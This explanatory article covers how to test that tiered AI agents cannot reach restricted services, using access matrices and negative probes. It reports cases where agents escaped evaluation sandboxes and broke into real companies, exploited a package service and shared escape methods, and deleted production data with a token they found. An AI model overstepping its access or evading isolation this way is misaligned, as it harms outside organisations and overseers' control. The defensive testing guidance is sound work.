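# Testing that a low-privilege AI agent cannot reach restricted cloud services

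## Access tiers for AI agents and what an isolation test checks

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts through tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a service's programming interface. Organisations that run many agents often sort them into tiers and give each tier its own accounts, credentials and network access. An isolation test checks whether these access limits work. A tester works from inside a low tier, tries to reach something reserved for a higher one, and records whether the system blocks the attempt and, if so, which component blocks it.

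### How an agent gets its reach

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an agentic AI system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, picks out a request such as a shell command, carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. What the agent can reach therefore depends on where the commands run and which requests the harness will carry out.

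An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one definition in the *Sandbox* entry is a restricted, controlled environment that prevents software from accessing any system resource it isn't authorised to use. Traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, is usually controlled with an allowlist, a list of the destinations the agent may contact. All other destinations are blocked. The glossary lists this term under its older name, in NIST's *whitelist* entry.

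An agent that can reach a service usually also needs a credential to use it. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves who is calling. Each credential has a scope, the set of operations it permits. For example, a token might let its holder read and comment on support tickets but not delete them. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe OAuth, a standard for issuing such tokens, as the primary way to authorise agents that connect to tools through the widely used Model Context Protocol.

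Many cloud services keep each customer's or team's data in a separate area, called a workspace or tenant, and serve all the workspaces from one address. An allowlist that admits the address therefore admits every workspace behind it. Silverlock, writing for the network company Cloudflare in *The Agent Access Model*, notes that a network control can restrict an agent to one workspace only if the protocol exposes the workspace or the traffic ends at a trusted point that can read it. Otherwise, only the credential and the service's checks on it keep the agent in its own workspace.

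Some model providers offer web search or code execution tools that run on the provider's machines, outside the sandbox. *Isolation Levels*, METR's guide to the platform it uses to evaluate AI models, advises treating the use of such a tool as granting network access, because the sandbox's network rules do not apply to it.

### Why organisations use tiers

All these limits are based on the principle of least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as restricting users, and processes that act for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks need. That minimum is hard to determine for agents. Booth and colleagues asked their reviewers, as an open question, how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

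In practice, the limits tend to loosen. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the agent needs to write, and the team grants more access than it had intended. Microsoft adds that access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can each look harmless, but the combination allows actions that nobody approved as a whole.

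Tiers are one way to keep this manageable. A tier is a class of agents that share one set of permitted accounts, credentials, tools and network destinations. Six agencies recommend a similar approach in the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, which is to put high-risk agents in separate domains and increase an agent's independence in steps. Every agent in a tier gets the access required by the agent that needs the most, so a tier seldom matches the minimum for each member. However, tiers leave the organisation with few enough boundaries to write down and test.

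Suppose a company has low-tier agents that sort customer-support tickets. They are allowed to use one workspace of a ticketing service and download software from a public package index. The company's billing account with a cloud provider belongs to a higher tier. It is a restricted resource for the ticket agents, meaning an account, service or network that their tier must not reach.

### Two designs: Hawk's isolation levels and AWS's graduated autonomy

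METR's platform, Hawk, has two levels, standard and strict. In both, a sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other evaluations. The levels differ in who may enable network access and in how strongly the sandbox isolates what runs inside it.

At the standard tier, a task can give its sandbox full internet access with one line in its own configuration file. The sandbox is usually an ordinary container, which shares the core of the operating system (the kernel) with whatever else runs on the same machine. At the strict tier, whoever configures the evaluation set, the batch of tasks that will run together, decides whether to allow internet access. If the set allows none, a task that requests it is refused at the start. Containers at this tier run without special privileges, and normally on a hardened layer that keeps them off the shared kernel. A task can request a tighter level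 than the rest of its set, but never a looser one.

Strict is also built to fail closed, so it refuses to start when the platform cannot confirm a control. If the installation has no hardened layer, METR has Hawk refuse the run instead of starting a weaker sandbox. Operators must request exceptions by name. For instance, tasks that need a graphics processor can run at strict, but that part of the sandbox then runs on the machine's own kernel.

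So the name of the level does not determine what an agent can reach. A strict evaluation set may list two package servers, or just a single asterisk that opens the entire internet. These are two different tiers under the definition above, and testing the first tells a tester very little about the second.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a scheme that places each agent in one of four tiers based on a score from 0 to 100, computed over the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.

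| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, regardless of how well it did in testing. To move up, it must hold a score five points above the next tier's floor for the whole 50-action window. It moves down when its score drops to the floor of its current tier, or immediately if its safety measure falls too low or the system detects injected instructions. An agent with a score of 73 could therefore be in T2 or T3, depending on its previous tier, so a tester has to look up its current tier.

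A gateway outside the agent's process checks every call the agent makes to its tools against written policies. It denies calls by default, and one "forbid" rule overrides any number of permissions. While the agent is on probation, a forbid rule blocks writing, executing and deleting. Promotion removes the rule and demotion puts it back. The gateway reads the agent's current tier at every call, which avoids a flaw the six agencies warn about, where a system checks permissions only at start-up and keeps honouring an outdated approval.

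AWS offers this as a pattern and reports no measurements of how well the boundaries held. For testing, the main difference from Hawk is that an AWS agent can change tier between two actions while keeping the same identity, whereas a Hawk sandbox keeps its level for the whole run. A test of the AWS pattern therefore also has to check that a write that succeeded before a demotion fails once the agent is demoted.

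### Instruction, configuration and tested refusal

A claim that the ticket agents cannot access billing may rest on any of three facts: someone told the agents not to, someone configured the system to stop them, or someone tried it from the agents' environment and the system blocked the attempt.

Telling an agent not to use restricted services has some value, since models usually follow their instructions. But as Silverlock puts it, "The prompt is not a perimeter." Text hidden in the data an agent reads can lead it to ignore an instruction, and a model can also produce an unsafe action without such text. The six agencies also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Microsoft lists relying on prompts instead of hard authorisation boundaries as a common pitfall.

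Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" and to avoid "You do not have internet access". The instruction makes sense whether or not the network is open, but the claim about access can be false. It was false in the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where a misconfiguration had left the internet open. A false claim does not close the network, and it gives the agent a wrong premise to reason from.

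Configuration is much better evidence. By reading the allowlist, an operator can check every entry and confirm that no billing service is on it, which no single attempted connection can do. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, Hawk does not yet run an escape probe before a sensitive evaluation, so users should generate the final settings and confirm that the lists of permitted hosts and address ranges contain only what they intended.

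Still, a setting records only what someone requested, and a reviewer has to know which setting applies. In Hawk installations that route sandbox traffic through a proxy, the usual field for permitted hosts is empty, and the real list is in a separate network policy. A reviewer who checks only the usual field may conclude that the sandbox can reach nothing, when it can reach every host in that policy. According to the same guide, Hawk's always-on network guarantees apply to only one type of sandbox, and users of other types must check isolation with the provider. Strict will not start unless the platform confirms that its controls are in place. This check goes further than reading a settings file, but it does not include attempting a forbidden connection.

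A negative access test tries to reach a restricted service and passes only if the intended control blocks the attempt. Each attempt, called a probe, must come from inside the tier and use the tier's own identity. For the ticket agents, the tester would open a shell in the same kind of sandbox, take the token those agents use, and request a record from the billing account. If the billing service refuses because the token lacks permission, the test passes, provided that permission check was the control under test. A request that fails because the tester misspelled the address does not count as a pass, because no control blocked it. A refusal on the tester's own laptop with the tester's own login does not count either, because it concerns a different identity on a different network.

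A passed test covers only one route, with one credential, at one moment. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a sandbox as a bounded experiment and proposes that a claim based on it is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence the claim needs. The claim that the ticket agents cannot reach billing needs evidence about the network, the token and the tools. If the company has probed the network thoroughly but never tried the token, it can claim only that the sandbox has no direct route to billing.

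### How it differs from functional and behaviour tests

Most software teams already run functional tests on their agents, which check that permitted actions work, such as opening a ticket or downloading a package. Excess privilege never makes such a test fail. An agent with administrator rights over the whole company would pass every functional test written for the ticket tier. This helps explain the drift that Microsoft describes, where a team grants a broad role to unblock a pilot and never revisits it once the workflow "works". Testing only forbidden actions is also insufficient, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass by blocking everything. A probe therefore needs a positive control, the same attempt made where access is allowed, to show that it would have succeeded if the boundary were open.

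A behaviour test checks what the agent chooses to do. In AWS's scheme, the delivery pipeline runs each new version of an agent against adversarial cases, such as requests to leak data, before it goes live, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. This is a sensible safeguard, but a pass may only mean that the agent never tried to make an unauthorised call. The gateway lists only the tools that policy could permit, so the agent may not have known about the others, and AWS observes that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. A negative access test of the same gateway would call a hidden tool by name and check whether the gateway refuses.

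Unlike a firewall's rules, an agent's choices can also change with a new prompt or a model update, and the six agencies note that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A probe avoids this problem because an ordinary script can attempt access with the tier's credentials, without involving a model. The result then applies to both well-behaved and badly behaved agents, as long as they would take the same route as the script.

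The probe cannot measure what the agent does inside the boundary. METR writes, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." A ticket agent with no access to billing can still close the wrong tickets or send customer details to a destination on its allowlist. As an example of the second risk, METR notes in its network guide that data can leave even Hawk's tightly filtered networks in an upload to a permitted package index.

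## Cases in which the real boundary differed from the intended one

In 2026, several organisations discovered that their AI agents could reach systems they had believed were closed. The published accounts describe three types of gap: a network connection left open, a permitted service with flaws that let the agent bypass a blocked connection, and a credential that granted more access than its owner knew. A test for one type can pass even when another is present.

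### An open connection

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests, built by an outside firm called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic intended the test environments to be sealed off from the internet and told the models they were, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

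Nobody noticed this while the exercises were running. Anthropic began searching old transcripts on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the search began and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic explains in a later assessment of the models' behaviour that in August it found transcripts the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident from January, about six months before anyone knew that a model could get out.

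The first review covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got out and then broke into something, so this is not a failure rate for the boundary. A run with an open connection that the model never used is not among the six. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar or worse severity, but that result also measures harm rather than how often the boundary failed.

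Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, so a tester relying on the models' behaviour to reveal the gap could have watched thousands of runs and seen nothing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, with incidents usually occurring hundreds of turns into a run. In one run, Claude took about 1,800 actions on its assigned target before it turned to a real company with nearly the same name. The gap was part of the environment's setup, so it was presumably there from the start of every affected exercise. A short script run in the right place could have found it in seconds by trying to load an outside web page.

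The agent's own machine was not always the right place to test from. In the exercise with the similarly named company, the agent's container had direct internet access, and a probe from there would have connected. In another exercise, the agent reached the internet through the practice targets, which were connected to it. In the exercise given to Claude Mythos 5, credentials left in the environment gave the model a way out, and it was on the real internet by its 30th action. A tester who probed only from the starting machine, with only the credentials issued at the start, could have recorded a pass in the last two exercises. Anthropic wrote that careful validation of all internet access paths beforehand would have helped. Those paths include the ones from any machine the agent is meant to take over.

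The two companies' accounts also differ on the extent of the gap. Irregular writes that the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and that the fourth involved yet another challenge from the same supplier. If Anthropic is right, passing one exercise is weak evidence about the next, even if the same firm supplied both. Irregular's lessons include documenting each exercise's setup more clearly, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding. Companies that share a boundary have to agree in writing on what it is before either can test it.

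Other developers had used the same supplier. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from an exercise meant to be sealed (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*). Meta confirmed a case in August. The software developer Simon Willison's running list of such incidents, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), adds three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May. Google had known of them since July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

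The public count of incidents is probably a minimum. Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The company's postmortem also gave no total, The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

On 31 August Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, so one wrong setting was enough to open everything. It said the other layers it had needed included a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed where it should be. Anthropic had also checked its internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. Such gaps seldom become public because nobody outside gets hurt, but a probe would have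 flagged them just as it would have flagged the harmful ones.

### A flaw in a permitted service

In OpenAI's incident, the boundary worked as designed, but agents still reached the internet through a service they were allowed to use. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described an isolated environment for testing hacking ability, in which agents could use the network only to install software packages. They did so through an internal service that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. When an agent tried to connect directly to the internet on 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service, which let them use its internet connection.

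A plain connection test would have passed here, because the intended control would have blocked the tester's script from reaching an outside address. But the test would have covered only the direct route.

Agents could also misuse the package service without exploiting a new flaw. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that many workloads shared one credential, which it had issued so that agents could fetch packages. Agents in separate sandboxes used that credential to leave files for one another on the service. Runs that were supposed to be isolated could therefore pass on what they had learned, including ways to get out of their sandboxes.

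A scripted test could have caught this part. The tester tries to store a harmless marked file in the service from one sandbox and read it from a second. A tier that only downloads packages needs neither ability, but the agents had both by mid-May.

The dates in OpenAI's report show how long the gap lasted and how often somebody saw part of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the package service |
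| 12 May | An agent posts the first message asking others for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an evaluation and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After the service breaks down, responders find that agents had gained administrator access, and take it offline |
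| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt service without the shared credential; three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and stops the evaluation |

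OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singles out the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the significance of the message board when they handled the July outage. Monitoring had produced the evidence, but nobody had decided in advance that an agent crossing this boundary was reason enough to stop the run.

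The events of 6 July are the most useful example for anyone who retests after a repair. OpenAI had removed the shared credential and blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable. Three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service then failed, but about 35 hours later agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw. The failed attempts had returned a general error code for a bad request, which does not by itself show that a control had blocked them.

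A fixed list of scripted probes would probably have missed the flaws, since nobody knew of them. But a tester could more easily have checked whether the machine running the package service could itself contact addresses that have nothing to do with packages. The agents used that machine to reach a public bug tracker, so a probe from it would presumably have connected. This result would not have revealed the flaws, but it would have shown that only the correctness of the service's code kept the agents off the open internet.

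The service's storage also contained material left by agents in earlier runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used that material to regain administrator access. A freshly installed copy would not have contained it, so a pass in a test of that copy would not have applied to the service that agents had been using for days.

### A credential with more scope than its owner knew

The third type of gap appeared during ordinary commercial work at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident first-hand in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing.* The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on staging, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes before making them in production, the live system that customers use.

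An AI agent at PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held production data and the recent backups. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed that kind of access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a single request to Railway deleted the database and its backups. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

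Some of the story rests on the agent's own explanation, so The Verge advises caution. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", according to robotcentral's *AI agent goes rogue*. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what produced the action. Whatever the agent's reasons, the token worked on production and this surprised its owner, which is the finding that matters for testing.

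PocketOS learned of the gap when the deletion happened. The appropriate test for such a gap is to try to use the token to change a canary record, a harmless, uniquely marked item placed in production for this purpose. A network test would not have helped, because the agent reached production through the provider's ordinary API, and blocking that API would also have blocked legitimate work. A functional test would have passed, because the token did everything the staging work required.

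The tester would first have to know that the token was there. The agent had come across it, so a list of the credentials that PocketOS meant the agent to use might well have left it out. Mythos 5 likewise got out with credentials that it found during its task. A tester therefore needs to search the agent's environment, including old configuration files and scripts, for anything that works as a credential, and try each one against the restricted resources. Those resources should include the backups, which offer little protection against a credential that can delete both them and the original data in a single request.

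### Internet access granted on purpose

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

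AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. A tester who probed the connection would have found it open, as AISI intended. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems.

AISI wanted to limit how agents used the connection. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network and leave everything else alone. OpenAI's account of the incident says that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations but had none in this one. A tester who tried to name the control that was supposed to block out-of-scope actions would have found this problem before sending any probes.

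The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection for earlier generations of models, and says it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as the models became more capable.

In a later assessment, Anthropic measured how well an instruction works as a boundary. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a message that limited the model to the systems named in its task. When this message was the last thing in the model's context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns came after the message, and in 40% when three did. Without the message, it never stopped. The instruction's effect faded within a few steps, and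 runs of this kind last for hundreds or thousands of steps.

### Were these only operational failures in unusual tests?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment. According to The Record, Irregular's spokesperson stressed that there had been no sandbox escape and no "sophisticated cyber action". OpenAI and AISI both point out that they had turned off safeguards that normally accompany the models. On this view, the incidents came from mistakes in setting up artificial exercises, and a company whose agents sort support tickets has little to learn from them.

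The first half of the reply strengthens the case for testing. Isolation tests exist to catch operational failures, and a connection someone left open by mistake is the easiest kind to catch.

Anthropic has also withdrawn part of the claim, and by 31 August it no longer believed that operational issues alone explained the incidents. In a later assessment, it found that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence that way in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

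In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. An organisation that leaves a boundary open therefore can't rely on the agent to notice and stop.

The point about unusual settings is stronger. The models in these exercises were told to carry out attacks, and some exercises gave them no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with a commercial product's harness and system prompt. A ticket agent with a solvable job and normal safeguards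 is much less likely to try to get past its restrictions.

These cases also can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, although the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta and Google later reported failures too, but these were not independent, because they trace back to the same supplier. People found most of these gaps because something had gone wrong, so the cases are a poor sample of boundaries in general.

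A demanding task and missing safeguards affect how likely an agent is to use a gap, but the gap exists with or without them. PocketOS's agent was doing routine development work with a commercial tool, not a hacking exercise, and the token it found was valid for production before the agent started.

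## Turning a tier's restrictions into a list of tests

An organisation usually starts by stating a tier's restrictions in a sentence, such as "this tier has no access to customer records". Somebody has to define the terms in that sentence before a tester can check it. "Customer records" might mean only the live account, or also its backups and the copy that developers use for testing. "Access" might mean reading a record, changing one, or just opening a connection to the service that holds them. If an agent can load the service's login page but can't log in, two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the restriction holds.

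### The access matrix

Filling in a table called an access matrix requires making those decisions. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes the matrix as a general model of how computer systems control what programs may access. Each row is a domain, a context in which a program has certain powers. Each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what the row's domain may do to the column's object, such as read or write it.

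A tier is a domain in this sense. For testing, it helps to split Lampson's cells so that each covers one operation and holds one decision:

A(tier, resource, operation) = allow or deny

If the tier in the sentence is called "reader", the sentence becomes three cells:

- A(reader, customer records, connect) = deny
- A(reader, customer records, read) = deny
- A(reader, customer records, write) = deny

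Connect means opening a network connection to the resource's address and getting a response. Read means retrieving a canary record, and write means adding or changing one. A probe can disprove any of the three statements.

Every deny cell needs a negative access test, and every allow cell needs a functional test. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017; NIST Special Publication 800-192) includes both requirements in its definition of a safe policy, under which no one can gain an unauthorised privilege and privileges remain available to everyone who should have them.

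### A worked example with 45 cells

Suppose a company has three tiers of coding agents. Readers review code, builders change it, and operators look after the live systems. The matrix covers five resources: a package mirror (an internal server with copies of public software packages), the staging and production workspaces of one code-hosting service, an account that holds customer records, and a finance network. Three tiers, five resources and three operations give 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 cells. The table lists what each tier may do, and every other cell is a deny cell.

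| Resource | Reader | Builder | Operator | Deny cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | connect, read | connect, read | connect, read | 3 |
| Staging workspace | connect, read | connect, read, write | connect, read, write | 1 |
| Production workspace | connect | connect | connect, read, write | 4 |
| Customer-records account | nothing | nothing | connect, read, write | 6 |
| Finance network | nothing | nothing | nothing | 9 |

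That gives 22 allow cells and 23 deny cells. The reader has ten of the deny cells, the builder nine and the operator four, so even the most trusted tier needs negative tests.

All three tiers are allowed to connect to production because it shares a hostname with staging, but readers and builders aren't allowed to do anything there. The code-hosting service's permission check has to stop them, so their negative tests for production check that reads and writes fail. A test that expected the connection itself to fail would raise an alarm on every run, and the team would probably learn to ignore it.

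The mirror's three deny cells need tests because OpenAI's agents left files for one another on a similar service. These cells would be easy to leave out, since people think of a mirror as something agents only download from.

To turn a deny cell into a test, the tester specifies the exact request, the identity and place to send it from, and the control that should refuse it. For A(builder, production, write), the tester uses the builder's token to send a request from a builder's sandbox to change a canary file in the production workspace. The service's permission check should refuse it.

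Some cells overlap because they end up testing the same control. If the network stops a builder from connecting to the customer-records account, the builder's read and write probes will also fail there, before they reach the account's permission check. All three passes then depend on one network rule. To find out whether the account would also refuse the builder's token, the tester has to present the token from somewhere that can connect to the account.

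### Running the matrix as a test suite

The *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes how to keep the whole matrix in one file that the tests read. Its sample application has three roles (anonymous visitor, basic user and administrator) and four services, for reading one message, reading all messages, creating a message and deleting a message. For each service, the file lists the roles that may call it and the response codes that mean "allowed" and "refused", here 200 and 403.

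Each role has one test, which calls all four services as that role and compares each response with the file. The test reports an error if a service returns 200 to a role that isn't on its list or 403 to a role that is. It reports any other code as an unexpected result, so a crashed service doesn't count as a refusal. Editing the file also changes the tests.

The sample has twelve combinations of role and service, nine allowed and three forbidden. In OWASP's example of a failed run, all twelve work, so anonymous visitors can create and delete messages and basic users can delete them, which are the three forbidden combinations. Functional tests alone would have shown no failures.

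The sample needs two changes for agent tiers. The first is to use the tokens that are actually in the tier's environment. The sample's code instead asks the application's login system for a new token for each role. A new token has the permissions that the role grants today, whereas the token that PocketOS's agent found had more permissions than its owner knew.

The sample also checks only the response code, not the content. That isn't enough for a search tool, which may report success whether it returns an empty list or somebody else's records. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sketches a better test for this case. An agent limited to finance documents searches for salary data in a collection that holds a restricted human-resources document. The test passes only if the document is absent from the results and the audit log contains a denial. The log check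 is needed because a broken search would also leave the document out of the results.

OWASP adds that some matrices need a further dimension for data, when a role may use a feature on some records but not on others. The worked example needs one because builders may read code in the staging workspace but not in the production workspace, and a single column for "code-hosting service" could not record that difference.

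### Faults in the policy and in the matrix

Hu and colleagues sort the faults in access policies into four classes, which show up in different tests.

| Fault | Example from the three tiers | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege leakage | A builder can read production | A deny cell |
| Privilege blocking | An operator cannot read customer records | An allow cell |
| Privilege conflict | One rule admits builders to production and another forbids them | Either, depending on which rule the service applies |
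| Cyclic inheritance | Builders inherit permissions from operators, who inherit from builders | A request that never gets a decision |

Access can leak without anyone assigning the wrong permission directly. Suppose an administrator adds the builders to a wider "engineering" group that can read production. That makes A(builder, production, read) wrong, even though nobody changed the builders' own settings. A reviewer who checked only those settings would miss the fault, but a probe would succeed and expose it.

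The matrix can be wrong too. Its cells have to record what the resource owners want. Exporting the company's current permissions is quicker, but then nearly every test will pass, including those for permissions that nobody intended. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) cites several attempts to translate written requirements into formal rules automatically. That may save work, but a person still has to decide what the requirements cover, such as whether "customer records" includes the backups.

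Hu and colleagues recommend writing the safety requirements separately from the policy model, then checking the model against them before testing the real system. In the worked example, one requirement is that no tier may use the finance network, which determines nine cells. Another is that a tier allowed to read a resource must also be allowed to connect to it. A short script can check 45 cells against requirements like these. For larger policies, NIST built a tool that checked the policy model and generated test cases, but its *Access Control Policy Testing* page now lists the project as archived and unsupported.

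The list of requirements may have gaps. To find them, Hu and colleagues invert one rule at a time in a copy of the policy and check whether any requirement then fails. In their example, a university policy has two rules. Faculty may view and assign grades, and students may receive them. The requirements are that students cannot assign grades, that faculty can, and that nobody can both assign and receive them. Inverting the faculty rule breaks the requirement that faculty can assign grades. Inverting the student rule breaks no requirement, so the list catches one of the two inversions and scores 50%. Adding a requirement that students can receive their grades raises the score to 100%.

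That score is little evidence of how well the list tests prohibitions. Both rules in the example grant access, so inverting them can only take access away. The two requirements about what faculty and students can do would score 100% even if the list had no prohibitions. To test the prohibitions, the tester has to introduce mistakes that open access, such as deleting a condition from a rule. That mistake is one of the eight faults in a longer list that Hu and colleagues give. In the worked example, one rule lets operators read and write production. If the tester deletes the words that limit it to operators, all four deny cells for production should fail.

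### How many tests to run

Hu and colleagues give an example with three subjects, five objects, two actions and two possible decisions, which make 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 test cases. These cases pair each of the 30 possible requests with both "grant" and "deny", but only one decision per request is correct. *Property Verification for Access Control Models via Model Checking*, by Hu, Kuhn and Xie, uses a program called a model checker to find the correct decision, which leaves one test per request. Each cell of the tier matrix already contains the correct decision, so its 45 cells give 45 tests.

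The number grows quickly when a decision also depends on conditions, such as the time of day or whether a person has approved the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions would turn 45 cells into 46,080. With 50 such conditions, which Hu and colleagues do not consider unusual, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations for a single request. Confirming that the right users get in is still easy, because it takes only one test for each set of conditions that grants access. It is hard to show that no other combination grants access.

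They use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of conditions of a chosen size, such as two or three. Their example is a rule with five yes-or-no conditions, which should refuse access for 24 of the 32 possible combinations. Fourteen tests cover every three-way combination of values that does not by itself grant access. That is only modestly fewer than 24, but the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions. Together with the tests for granted access, these tests will catch any fault that involves up to three conditions, and some that involve more.

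However, covering arrays are a poor way to shorten the matrix itself. Hu and colleagues demonstrate pairwise testing on a simplified military policy with three clearance levels, three file levels and two actions, or 18 possible requests. Nine tests cover every pair of values, but they include only three of the six requests the policy forbids. One of the three missing requests is a user with the highest clearance writing to a file at the lowest level, which the policy's "no write down" rule exists to prevent.

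The same method would cover every pair in the 45-cell matrix with 15 tests, but it would leave 30 cells untested. If the company's only mistake were letting builders write to production, 15 tests chosen without that cell in mind would miss it about two times in three. It is better to run all 45 tests and use covering arrays only for any conditions attached to them.

Some systems can do more than allow or deny a request. The authorisation check in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), for example, can also escalate it. If escalation means asking a person, the cell needs at least two tests, one with the approval missing and one with it present. The same check must deny a request if the agent's identity record has expired or the policy is unavailable. The matrix has no cells for these situations, so the tester has to add tests for them. These tests work best with a request that the matrix normally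 allows, because a request it denies would be refused anyway.

### What the matrix leaves out

A resource goes untested if nobody lists it. The worked example has no column for the open internet, so all 45 tests could pass in a sandbox with the kind of open connection that Anthropic discovered in July. The company could add a resource called "everything else", deny it to every tier, and test it with a few unrelated outside addresses. Those tests would reveal a fully open connection, but they couldn't prove that every unlisted address is blocked.

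The team that runs the agents may not know everything the company owns, so the inventory should draw on several records. Cloud bills, the list of applications staff can sign in to, and any credentials found in the sandbox can each reveal something the team forgot. Backups and copies need their own entries, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

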